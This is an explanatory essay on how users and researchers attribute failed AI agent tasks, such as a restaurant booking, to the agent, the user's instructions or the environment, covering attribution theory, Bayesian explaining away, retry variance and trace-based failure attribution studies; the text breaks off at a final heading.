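# Who gets the blame when an AI agent's task fails: the agent, the instructions or the environment

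## What does it mean to blame the agent, the instructions or the environment?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a calendar. Someone who delegates a task to an agent also hands over many of the choices about how to do it, and usually does not watch the steps in between. If the task fails, that person sees a bad result and has to work out why. Psychologists call a person's view of what caused an outcome an attribution. Attributions affect what people do next. A user who thinks the request was unclear will reword it, while one who thinks the agent is incompetent may stop using it, and either of them can be wrong.

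Booking a restaurant is now an ordinary task for an AI agent. Resy, a reservation service, has announced that ChatGPT users can book its US restaurants without leaving the chatbot, and Android Authority reported similar arrangements with Yelp and OpenTable. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a quiet restaurant near the office for Friday, and the agent later reports that it could not find a suitable table.

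Quite different failures could leave the user with that same message. The agent may have opened the right restaurant's page and misread it, taking Thursday's full calendar for Friday's. The request may have been too vague, because the user never said what counts as "quiet" or "near", and the agent looked only for places within five minutes' walk whose reviews contain the word "quiet" and found none. Or the booking site may have been down all afternoon.

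### The three candidates

The agent is the AI model together with the software that runs it and keeps track of its progress. It is to blame for a failure when it had what it needed but read, planned or acted wrongly. For example, in 2025 a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI gave OpenAI's Operator agent a picture of a grocery list, and the agent read "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15".

The instructions are everything the user told the agent, including the request, standing rules such as "never book anywhere without step-free access", and any background. They are underspecified if they leave open a choice that affects whether the user is satisfied, as the word "quiet" does. The environment is everything outside the agent that it works with: websites, external services, tools, data and permissions.

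Engineers divide failures in much the same way. The software for *tau bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents, includes a tool that assigns the fault in a failed run to the user, the agent or the environment, and then classifies the type of fault. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read failed runs step by step and sorted the root causes into nine categories. They defined the root cause as the first failure from which the agent never recovered. Five of the categories belong to the agent: it ignored an instruction or plan, invented information, sent a tool a malformed command, misread what a tool returned, or misunderstood the goal. Two others, a missing tool and an unreachable service, belong to the environment.

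The remaining two categories fit less neatly. Barke and colleagues' category for blocked runs covers login pages and paywalls but also refusals under safety policies, and some of those policies are arguably part of the agent. Their category for underspecified requests covers omissions by both the agent and the user.

### Where the borders are hard

The first difficulty is how to classify permissions. Suppose the restaurant wants a card to hold a Friday table, and the user has switched off the agent's access to payment cards. To decide whether a block caused a failure, Barke and colleagues ask whether the plan would have been feasible and correct without it. Here it would have been, so the cause lies in the environment, even though the user created that part of the environment. If the user had instead typed "don't give anyone my card number", the same wish would count as an instruction. The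 definitions can therefore place the cause in either the environment or the instructions, although the user could have changed it in both cases.

Tools that the vendor supplies raise a similar problem, because users may see the agent and its booking connector as one product, while engineers see them as separate. According to Android Authority, people who book through Yelp inside ChatGPT have to go to Yelp to change the reservation. An agent with only that connector cannot move a reservation from seven to eight o'clock, however well it understands the request. That is a limit of the environment, even if one company sells both the agent and the connector. If the connector works but the agent sends it a date in the wrong format, the agent is the cause of the failure.

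Blame is harder still to assign when the agent could have asked about an ambiguity in the instructions. ChatGPT Agent handled such ambiguities differently in two journalists' tests. In Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT Agent to order a pizza to my house*, the user had not said which pizza to buy. Without asking, the agent put three apparently random ones in the basket, deleted two and went on swapping. In TechRadar's *I tried using ChatGPT Agent to plan a date night*, the request also left out details, but the agent asked which showing the user wanted and where to sit in the theater before buying anything.

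Researchers disagree on how to classify such a gap. Barke and colleagues call a request underspecified if a necessary fact appears nowhere in the evidence and the agent either went ahead without it or failed to ask. Their label refers to the user's intent, but the test also depends on what the agent did. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category for missing information but treats it as a reasoning failure of the agent, because its taxonomy sorts failures by where in the run they appear. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) is stricter about blaming the agent. It counts a failure against the agent only if the agent could have avoided it, and excludes cases where the information was absent. If the user had said "book the terrace if it will be dry" and the agent dropped the request without checking a forecast it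 had access to, the error would be avoidable. The same paper also describes users who don't correct an agent's wrong assumption. For example, a user who sees "searching within five minutes' walk" and says nothing has had a chance to correct the request.

An open choice in the instructions and the agent's failure to ask about it are best read as joint causes, so an account that names only one is incomplete. Leaving out the user's side can distort even a formal test. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks of τ-bench lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including ambiguous descriptions, contradictory policies and wrong answer keys. The top-ranked agent completes 58.4% of the 50 tasks, but the top score is 83.1% on the 26 tasks that Princeton HAL kept after removing the faulty ones. Some of the removed tasks may have been harder, but a good part of what looked like agent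 failure probably came from the tasks and their grading.

### Cause, blame and liability

A cause can explain a failure without being to blame for it. If lightning knocked out the booking site, the outage explains why no table was booked, but nobody did anything wrong. From here on, blaming a cause means judging that it was at fault because it should have been different.

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how people come to blame someone. They notice that an event violated a norm and look for a person or group that caused it. If they find no one responsible, they may be angry, but they don't blame anyone. If they do find someone, they consider whether the act was intentional. For an intentional act, they weigh the reasons behind it. For an unintentional one, they consider whether the person or group should have prevented the outcome and whether they could have.

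Failed bookings are nearly always unintended, so blame depends mostly on obligation and capacity. The user could easily have named a street, but whether they should have is debatable if the agent could have asked. The site's operator could perhaps have kept a backup running, and if so, the operator bears some blame for the outage.

Malle and colleagues wrote about people and groups, and whether software can deserve blame in their full moral sense is an open question. The looser sense given above does not depend on the answer, because a user can think the agent should have read the calendar correctly without thinking it has a conscience. The order of the steps is also disputed. Spellman replied in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that judgments of cause and blame influence each other, so a user already annoyed with the agent may be more inclined to see it as the cause.

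Still, the two judgments can differ, as in a case Fortune (2026) reported. A user named Yue had tried out an agent for weeks in a test inbox. In the real inbox, by her account, the agent lost her original instruction, and she had to run to her computer. Yet she called the episode a "rookie mistake", apparently her own. Perhaps the agent caused the trouble and she blamed herself for trusting it with the real inbox.

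Legal liability is a separate matter and not the subject here. Van der Woerdt and Haselager point out in *When robots appear to have a mind* that a juvenile may be able and motivated to commit a crime but, under many legal systems, not be fully accountable for it. Who must compensate whom for a failed task depends on law and contract.

### Ideas from attribution theory

*50 Years of Attribution Research* (Rudolph and Reisenzein, 2008) describes the psychologist Fritz Heider's 1958 book, *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, as the starting point of research on attribution. Heider distinguished causes within the person who acts from causes in that person's surroundings, which later writers call internal and external causes. For example, a student might fail an exam because of poor preparation, an internal cause, or because the exam was unfair, an external one.

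Delegation complicates this because there are two actors, the user and the agent. A vague request is external to the agent but internal to the user, for whom the agent and the booking site are both external causes. Anyone who claims that people make "external attributions" for a failed agent task therefore has to specify whether they mean external to the user or to the agent.

Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, kept Heider's distinction under the name of locus and added two more dimensions. Stability is whether a cause lasts. Someone who rows across a lake may owe the success to the lake's narrowness, which will be there tomorrow, or to the wind, which may not. Controllability is whether somebody could have changed the cause at will. Weiner (2018) later stressed that one must say who that somebody is, since noisy roommates are beyond a student's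 control but not beyond their own. Applied to the booking, the dimensions separate causes that the three candidates lump together:

| Why there was no table | Candidate | Stability | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread one cluttered page | Agent | Temporary | The agent's developer, in part |
| The agent cannot read this type of calendar | Agent | Lasting until an update | The agent's developer |
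| "Quiet" and "near" had no stated meaning | Instructions | Temporary, unless it is a habit | The user, or the agent by asking |
| The booking site was down | Environment | Temporary | The site's operator |
| No restaurant nearby takes online bookings | Environment | Lasting | The restaurants |
| The user had withheld card access | Environment | Lasting until the user changes it | The user |

These dimensions describe causes as people perceive them, so two users may fill in the table differently. Stability has the clearest consequence. Weiner argued that people's expectations about the next attempt depend on whether they think the cause will last, not on its locus. He conceded that none of the supporting studies was conclusive on its own, but they agreed with one another. One of them, on faulty products, is fairly close to the present case. Customers who blamed a bad company expected more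 trouble and wanted their money back, whereas those who suspected a bad shipment expected the next item to be fine and preferred an exchange. By the same logic, a user who thinks the site was down will try again, but one who thinks the agent cannot read calendars has little reason to.

Blame depends more on controllability. People tend to blame a student who did not try and to feel sorry for one who lacked the ability. Van der Woerdt and Haselager tested whether this carries over to machines by showing 63 people videos of small humanoid robots failing at tasks. In one scene, the robot either drops a toy giraffe on the way to a box, suggesting a lack of ability, or grasps it properly and then throws it away, suggesting a lack of effort. Viewers who saw an apparent lack of effort blamed the robots more than those who saw an apparent lack of ability (2.04 against 1.55 on a five-point scale).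 Both scores are low, and anger did not differ. The gap in blame also disappeared once the researchers controlled for how unpredictable the robots seemed, so surprise may explain the gap as well as perceived effort does.

The last idea is self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame something else for failure. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of drivers who attribute accidents to the weather or other drivers, and near misses to their own skill. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) pooled the research, and Coalson gives the average effect as 0.96 standard deviations over 266 studies, which is large. Vanity is only part of the explanation. Shepperd and colleagues note that people usually expect to succeed through their own ability and effort,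 so when they fail, they consider these causes last.

In the booking case, the bias would make the user less likely to blame the wording of the request. It would not make them more likely to blame the agent than the website, since both are external to the user. People also protect groups they belong to, so a user who thinks of the agent as a partner might avoid blaming it too and blame the website instead. The bias is only a tendency, as Yue's "rookie mistake" shows.

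### Judging without seeing the steps

The viewers in the robot experiment could tell a dropped giraffe from a thrown one because they watched it happen. Someone who arrived afterwards would have found an empty box either way. The user of a booking agent is usually in the latecomer's position. The agent's steps are unseen, meaning the user did not watch them or cannot readily inspect them. A trace, which records the agent's steps, tool calls and results, may still exist.

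People explain outcomes even without a trace. In many of the studies that Weiner reviewed, researchers told participants only that someone had succeeded or failed, and participants readily supplied causes. Shepperd and colleagues add that people often accept the first plausible explanation that occurs to them. But according to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities expect a person who blames someone to point to evidence, and a user without a trace lacks evidence about the agent's steps.

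The result is a poor substitute for that evidence. According to *AgentAtlas* (2026), judging by the final answer is most misleading for failures along the way. An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, or fail because an early error that it could have repaired spread through everything after it. The outcome may then point to the wrong candidate. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned on that basis. At step 51 a safety filter blocked the run. Even with the whole trace available, their automatic diagnosis identified the block as the cause, while the human annotators had traced the failure back to the mistaken assumption about the download.

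A user without the trace must judge from the result, prior beliefs about agents and booking sites, and the agent's report. Repeated attempts can add evidence, because an agent that fails on several sites shows a different pattern from one that fails on only one. The psychologist Harold Kelley turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. After one failed booking, however, the agent's report may be the user's only account of the steps. If the agent misread Friday's calendar, it will sincerely report that Friday was full.

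## What can a user work out from the result alone?

If the user sets aside the agent's report, they know only that they have no table for Friday. To find out what went wrong, they have to infer the causes from the effect. Probability theory has rules for this, but they cover only which faults were probably present, not which of them deserve blame.

### From one failure back to three causes

Suppose that on any given booking there is a 15% chance that the agent makes a serious error, a 20% chance that the instructions mislead it and a 10% chance that the booking service fails. These numbers are invented for illustration. Assume also that the three faults are independent and that any one of them ruins the task.

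The booking succeeds only if all three go right. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.612, so the chance of failure is 0.388. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular fault was present, given that the task failed. This is the chance of the fault beforehand, multiplied by the chance of failure when the fault is present (here 1), and divided by the overall chance of failure. For the agent, that is 0.15 / 0.388, or about 0.39. The same calculation gives about 0.52 for the instructions and 0.26 for the service.

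These add up to about 1.16. That would be an error if only one fault could be present at a time, but a booking can suffer from two or three at once. Out of 1,000 bookings, the failures divide like this:

| Faults present | Failed bookings |
|---|---|
| Agent only | 108 |
| Instructions only | 153 |
| Service only | 68 |
| Agent and instructions | 27 |
| Agent and service | 12 |
| Instructions and service | 17 |
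| All three | 3 |
| Total | 388 |

The agent made a mistake in 150 of these bookings, and in 42 of those something else was wrong too. About 15% of the failures have more than one fault, so adding the three chances together counts those failures two or three times.

A failure alone is also weak evidence of which fault caused it. Since each fault is enough to ruin the task, the failure multiplies all three starting chances by the same factor, about 2.6, so the instructions remain the most likely source of trouble. A user who initially put the agent's chance of erring at 0.40 would, after the same failure, get 0.70 for the agent and 0.35 for the instructions. Two people can therefore disagree about the cause of a failed booking even if both reason well. A more specific result, such as a table booked for Thursday, would help because an outage is very unlikely to cause it.

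The list of causes may also be incomplete. For example, every quiet restaurant near the office may have been full. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard formula, the noisy-or, which includes a "leakage" term for unlisted causes and allows each listed cause to produce the effect only some of the time. With a 0.10 chance that the restaurants were full, the agent's figure drops from 0.39 to 0.33.

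### What one more fact does

Now suppose the user learns that the booking service was down. In the table, the service failed in 100 bookings, and the agent also erred in 15 of those. The chance that the agent erred therefore falls from 0.39 back to 0.15, its value before the agent tried to book. The chance that the instructions were faulty also returns to its earlier value, 0.20.

This is known as explaining away. It works when one cause matters less to the outcome if the other is present. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) states this condition formally. In the booking case, an agent error raises the chance of failure from 0.20 to 1 if the service is up. If the service is down, the booking fails whether or not the agent makes an error.

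Harold Kelley described the same pattern in 1972 without the mathematics. When several causes could each produce an effect, finding one of them gives people less reason to suspect the others. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, give the example of someone who sees a wet lawn, credits the new sprinklers, and then reads that it rained overnight. They use "explaining away" when the chance of a cause falls back to its starting value and "discounting" when it falls below that, though many writers use the terms interchangeably.

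After a user hears about the outage, the simple sum still leaves a 0.15 chance that the agent made a mistake, the same as at the start. A user who decides that the agent must have done its job properly is assuming a lower chance than that. This can be right if one fault prevents the other. An agent that could not load the site never reached Friday's calendar, so it could not have misread it. But a half-working site may show odd pages that confuse the agent, and then news of trouble at the site should lower the chance of an agent mistake by less than the simple sum suggests.

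An outage may not make a booking fail, because the agent can often try again a minute later. If an outage ruins only half of the bookings it touches, news of it lowers the chance that the agent erred from 0.42 to 0.23, rather than all the way to 0.15. People seem to distinguish sharply between a cause that was present and one that had an effect. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, a 1977 report of three experiments, found that telling participants a second possible cause was present did not change how likely they thought it was that the first had played a part. They discounted the first cause only when they learned that the second had influenced the event. If users judge agents the same way, an outage notice on a status page may do little to clear the agent until somebody confirms that the outage stopped the booking, even though the notice alone should make an agent error seem less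 likely.

Ruling out one cause makes the others more likely. If the user learns that the service was working all day, their failure could be any of 288 of the 388. The agent erred in 135 of those and the instructions misled it in 180, so the chances of these two causes rise to 0.47 and 0.63.

Cruz and colleagues tested both kinds of inference on 37 people, using a made-up disease carried by several types of mosquito. When participants learned that a sick person had not been bitten by one type, they usually said, correctly, that a bite from another type was now more likely. When they learned that the person had been bitten by one type, they gave the correct answer, "less likely", no more often than chance. The researchers suspect this was because infected bites were so common in the story (70% for each type) that the correct fall was only about 4 percentage points, against a rise of about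 16. In the booking example, the fall is larger than the rise, with the chance that the agent was at fault falling 24 points when the service was down and rising 8 when it was not. If the researchers' explanation is right, users should find the outage easier to reason about than the mosquito bite. However, Rehder and Waldmann report in *Failures of explaining away and screening off* that people often break the rule because they tend to take one thing as a sign of others that go with it. A user who does this might trust the agent less after hearing about the outage.

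### Kelley's test as a set of trials

Besides the facts they receive, the user can gather their own. Kelley's covariation principle, from 1967, attributes an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. Kelley wrote about people's reactions to things and proposed three comparisons, which *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1990) sets out. Consistency is whether the person reacts to the thing in the same way on other occasions. Distinctiveness is whether the person reacts differently to other things. Consensus is whether other people react to the thing in the same way.

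For a failed booking, the agent takes the person's place and the site takes the place of the thing. Kelley's scheme then has no obvious slot for the instructions, because the same request goes along with the agent into every comparison. Cheng and Novick's version of the test can take any number of dimensions, so wording can be a fourth:

| Trial | Kelley's term | If it fails again, suspect | If it works, suspect |
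|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request later | Consistency | Something lasting in the agent, the wording or the site | An outage, a chance slip, or a lucky second guess at "quiet" |
| Reword it, same agent and site | None | The agent or the site, or a new wording that is no clearer | The old wording, or luck |
| Try another agent, same request and site | Consensus | The wording, the site, or a weakness both agents share | The first agent, though the second may only have guessed better |
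| Try another site, same agent and request | Distinctiveness | The agent or the wording | The first site, or this agent's trouble with that site |

Kelley's clearest patterns combine several rows. If the agent keeps failing, also fails on other sites, and other agents succeed with the same request, the agent is the most likely cause. If it keeps failing on one site but succeeds on others, and other agents also fail on that site, the site is the most likely cause. If the failure does not recur, the agent succeeds on other sites, and other agents succeed with the same request, the cause was probably temporary, such as an outage.

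A bad request produces a different pattern, in which every agent fails on every site, every time. Kelley's three comparisons then show no contrast. Strictly speaking, users can't infer a cause from them until they change the wording, but people draw a conclusion anyway. In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) gave participants descriptions of other people's behavior, along with information of Kelley's three kinds. Cheng and Novick report that 45% of McArthur's participants attributed the behavior to the person when the information showed no contrast. A user would make an equivalent mistake by blaming the agent for a request that no agent could have carried out. However, McArthur's cases were about people, and users may think about software differently.

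McArthur's participants also made little use of consensus. It accounted for 6% of the variation in how far they blamed the person, whereas consistency accounted for 41% in how far they blamed circumstances. Users who judged agents the same way would pay too little attention to whether other agents fail at the same task. Cheng and Novick doubted that this was a bias in reasoning, because consensus covers only other people's reactions to one thing on one occasion, and participants had to assume the rest. When Cheng and Novick gave 91 students the complete pattern in 15 problems, they found no bias toward the person or against consensus. Most users of agents will be closer to McArthur's participants, because they know almost nothing about how other agents handle other sites.

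### Why one retry is weak evidence

The covariation test is harder to apply because agents do not always do the same thing in the same conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails on repeated attempts at the same task. Low consistency is a problem because users cannot predict whether another attempt will succeed.

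*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent based on GPT-5 that attempted each of a set of desktop computer tasks ten times. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so on roughly four tasks in ten the same request sometimes worked and sometimes did not. Newer agents vary too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares five runs per task for five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Even with runs that failed for reasons such as a dead server left out, the result differed between runs on 27% to 42% of tasks, depending on the agent.

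Randomness in the model only partly explains why an agent can complete a task once and fail it the next time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues switched off that randomness for three smaller models, and all three still failed to repeat some of their successes. In another test, they made cosmetic changes to the screen between runs, and the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed three times out of three fell from 61% to 56%. A user who repeats a request an hour later may also be running it on a slightly different page.

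Retrying only after a failure can also mislead a user. Sediqin and colleagues found that, on a set of professional tasks called Agents' Last Exam, a recorded failure tended to be one of the agent's worse runs. The next attempt will therefore look better on average even if nothing has changed. If the user reworded the request in between, they will credit the new wording for the improvement.

If the agent succeeds after the user rewords the instructions, that may be only weak evidence that the old wording caused the failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user thinks it equally likely that the wording was at fault and that the agent had a bad run. If the wording was at fault, a clearer version will work 90% of the time. If it was a bad run, either version will work 60% of the time. A success after rewording then raises the chance that the wording was at fault from 0.50 to 0.60. A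 second failure would be more informative, because it lowers that chance to 0.20.

Clearer wording helps in practice, but so does trying again. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote task descriptions to state explicitly what the grading software would check. This raised GPT-5's average success rate from 58% to 68%, while up to five retries with the original wording and no specific feedback raised it to 65%. The model Kimi 2.5 gained more from retries than from clearer wording, rising from 51% to 62% with retries and to 56% with clearer wording. A user who rewords a request while trying again, and then succeeds, cannot tell which of the two helped.

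To reduce the effect of luck, a user can run the old and new wording several times each, preferably in alternation, and ask the agent to search without booking so that a success does not end the experiment. Few people will do this for a dinner reservation, and it does not remove luck altogether. When Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds of five runs per task, results varied between runs on 25% of the tasks in one round and 46% in the other, although the second set of tasks came from the first.

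### Faults that combine

All of this assumes that each fault can ruin the task by itself, but often it takes two. For example, an agent might assume that every calendar starts its weeks on Monday, while a restaurant's calendar starts them on Sunday. The agent looks for Friday in the fifth column, which is Thursday, and finds it full. Both faults are needed for this failure, because the agent's assumption is harmless on most sites and most agents can handle the restaurant's layout.

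Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) gives an account of causes like these. Neither the habit nor the layout is sufficient for the failure alone, but together they are. The combination is not necessary, because the user could also have lost the table because of an outage. On Mackie's account both count as causes, and it makes little sense to ask which was the real one.

Explaining away does not apply when both causes were necessary for the failure. Learning that the restaurant's calendar starts its weeks on Sunday should make the user more suspicious of how the agent reads calendars. People may still mention only one of the two causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), following the psychologist Denis Hilton, calls this backgrounding. A person selects one of several necessary causes as the explanation, without denying that the others were causes too. "The agent can't read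 calendars" and "that site has a strange calendar" could both be honest summaries of the same event.

Cheng and Novick's method can detect a pair like this, but it requires four failure rates. Suppose the agent fails in 80% of attempts on this site and 10% elsewhere, while other agents fail in 10% of attempts everywhere. Moving to this site adds 70 percentage points to the agent's failure rate but doesn't change the other agents' rate, so the combination of agent and site is the cause. If the other agents' rate also rose from 10% to 80%, the site would be enough to explain the failures. A user who has tried only one agent cannot tell these cases apart.

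Redundant faults cause the opposite problem. Suppose the agent wrongly enters Thursday's date while the site is rejecting every booking. Fixing only one of these faults would not have secured a booking, so by the natural test, "would it have worked without this fault?", neither is to blame. In the table of 1,000 bookings, the agent erred in 150 failures, but a perfect agent would have prevented only 108 of them. Redundant faults can also make retries misleading. A user who rewords a vague request while the site is still down will fail again and may wrongly conclude that the old wording was fine.

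The hardest case is an ambiguity that a better agent would have asked about. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a simulated user give the agent specific feedback after a failed attempt. Average success rose to between 73% and 77% for the three models they tested, higher than with clearer wording at the start or with plain retries. They conclude that agents need to resolve ambiguity during the task. But the simulated user had information from the grading, so its feedback could identify exactly what was missing. A real user who wants a "quiet" restaurant may not know what they mean by it until they see what the agent proposes.

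In the invented numbers, the 0.20 chance that the instructions mislead the agent could arise because 0.40 of requests leave something important open and the agent fails to ask about half of them. If failing to ask counts as the agent's fault as well as the user's, the agent contributed to every failure except the 68 that came from the service alone. The agent's figure then rises from 0.39 to 0.82 (320 of 388 failures), while the figure for the instructions stays at 0.52. More retries cannot settle which of the agent's figures is right, because both fit the same bookings and the choice depends only on whether the agent should have asked.

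## How often is each really at fault, and can the logs show it?

We can say that a user is wrong to blame the agent for a failed booking only by comparing the user's judgment with a better-informed one. The trace is the natural place to look for one. Engineers read traces to debug agents, and researchers now have language models read them too, a task they call automated failure attribution.

### From a failed run to a label

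*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the trace of a failed run as a numbered list of steps, each the output of one agent. Human annotators read the trace and label the earliest step whose error made the run fail, along with the agent that took it. A language model, which researchers call the judge, then reads the same trace without the label and gives its own answer.

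Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names the exact step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. Naming the right agent is easier, because one agent may act many times in a run. Some studies also accept answers close to the labeled step, such as those within three steps of it.

"Agent" has a narrower meaning here than in the restaurant example. Many of the runs come from systems in which several specialized agents divide up a task, such as one that plans and another that browses, but a user would see them as one agent. The judge can only choose among steps that these agents took, so it can get a perfect score without considering whether the request was vague or the site was down. The usual label can help to find where the agent went wrong, but it is based on the assumption that the agent did go wrong.

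Who&When, the 2025 dataset that set this pattern, contains 184 failed runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 come from CaptainAgent, which assembles its team of agents automatically, and 58 from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team. In the three methods first tested on the dataset, the judge read the whole trace at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the trace it thought contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault but only 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

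### What has improved since 2025

Simple methods now do somewhat better on the same runs. *DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step method with three models as a baseline. The method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. It named the right agent in 41% to 47%, which is no better than the best result from 2025. Training helps more. The model in *StepFinder* (2026), which learns to spot unusual changes from one step to the next, beat the language-model judges on Who&When at a much lower cost.

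Researchers also have far more data. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. The labels don't depend on an annotator's opinion, because the step with the inserted error is already known.

However, an inserted error can be easy to spot from its wording alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, by now an old model, found the faulty step in 58.8% of them. A simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found it in all 311. The classifier could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one, so the inserted errors must have been worded differently from ordinary steps.

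In these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error, which gave away the error's location. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with ordinary reasoning, the scores dropped by 31 to 99 points, because the models had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped.

Natural failures are a better test than inserted errors. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a dataset whose test set mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 natural failures. The judge reads each run turn by turn and has to name the faulty turn when it first raises an alarm, before it sees how the run ends. On the natural failures, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each right 54.5% of the time, and a word-based classifier was right 20% of the time. Always naming the fourth turn would be right in 26% of the whole test set.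 A good judge that reads the trace therefore finds the faulty turn in about half of natural failures, although 55 runs is a small sample.

### How far experts agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure can always be traced to a single step. For the study, three hired specialists with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI each read 289 traces and flagged every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one of them flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%.

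The experts disagreed partly about what the agent should have done. One expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another would let it start by writing code. In the booking case, one might fault the agent for not trying a second reservation site, which another would consider optional.

The work was also slow. Each specialist needed about 31 minutes per trace for the hand-built systems, whose traces averaged 33 steps, and about 14 minutes for each of the shorter traces. The three specialists spent about 346 hours in total. Few users would spend half an hour reading the log of a failed dinner reservation, even if they could understand it.

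Annotators agree more when the question is narrower. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. At least two agreed in 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the coding runs, which were about four times as long. Requiring only two of three to agree is a fairly lenient standard, but the result suggests that experts can often agree on the main error even if they disagree about smaller ones.

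In and colleagues argue that judges did badly on Who&When partly because it accepts only one label, so reasonable answers were marked wrong. They had judges rank the steps instead, and gave the most credit for ranking first the steps that all three experts had flagged. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built systems and 0.79 on the automatically generated ones, while a random ranking scored 0.13 and 0.31. By this measure, judges are much better than chance at reproducing expert opinion.

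### Restarting the agent to test a label

Experts can be wrong about what made a run fail. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked labels by experiment. They took failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the state of the computer after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. They took the share of continuations that succeeded as the agent's chance of success at that point. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in this chance from the step before.

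A failed booking might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the request | 0.60 | |
| 3 | Notes the wrong party size, which it always corrects later | 0.60 | 0% |
| 9 | Takes Thursday's full calendar for Friday's | 0.15 | 75% |
| 12 | Crosses the restaurant off its list without looking again | 0.06 | 15% |
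| 20 | Reports that there is no table | 0 | 10% |

The last column divides each fall by the starting chance, so the shares of a failed run add up to 100%. The earliest error is at step 3, but it did no harm. The decisive error is at step 9. The easiest one to fix may be at step 12, because adding a rule to reopen the calendar before rejecting a restaurant is simpler than improving the agent's vision. Three people could therefore each have a good reason to name a different step. Barke and colleagues look for the first error from which the agent never recovered, which here would be step 9.

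Shen and colleagues compared four judges' labels with measurements like these and found a poor match. On 47 failed runs, the judges named a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. Of the 162 labels, 7 fell on the decisive drop, 67 came before it and 88 came after it. Of those 88, 43 came when the agent had almost no chance of success left. About two thirds of the 162 labels were on steps where the agent's chance of success did not fall at all.

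The newer judges GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra repeated their own answers more reliably than older models did, but each also found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human engineer who labeled some of the same runs flagged only one of those ten. But when Shen and colleagues tested 10 of the steps the engineer had blamed, they found that the agent's chance of success did not fall at 5 of them.

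Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting it at the point a judge labelled lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points. Two thirds of the labels were for runs in which the agent's chance of success fell gradually, with no single step accounting for as much as half of the loss.

The method works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Of the 150 tasks that Shen and colleagues started with, the agent failed 28 in all eight attempts. On such tasks the chance of success is close to zero before the first step, so no step can lower it much. Either an impossible request or a task too hard for the agent would produce this pattern, and telling them apart would require a trial with new wording or another agent.

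Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to adopt this kind of experiment as a reporting standard. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), they point out that a reader of a finished trace cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They therefore ask for a comparison in which the same agent continues from the same restored state, with only the suspected cause changed.

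Restoring a state exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and restarted several identical copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a 5% tool failure rate, and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. When the files included it, all 24 matched. Nobody can restore a live booking site to an earlier state like this, so for a real failed reservation it may be impossible to establish the decisive step afterwards.

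### What kinds of fault turn up

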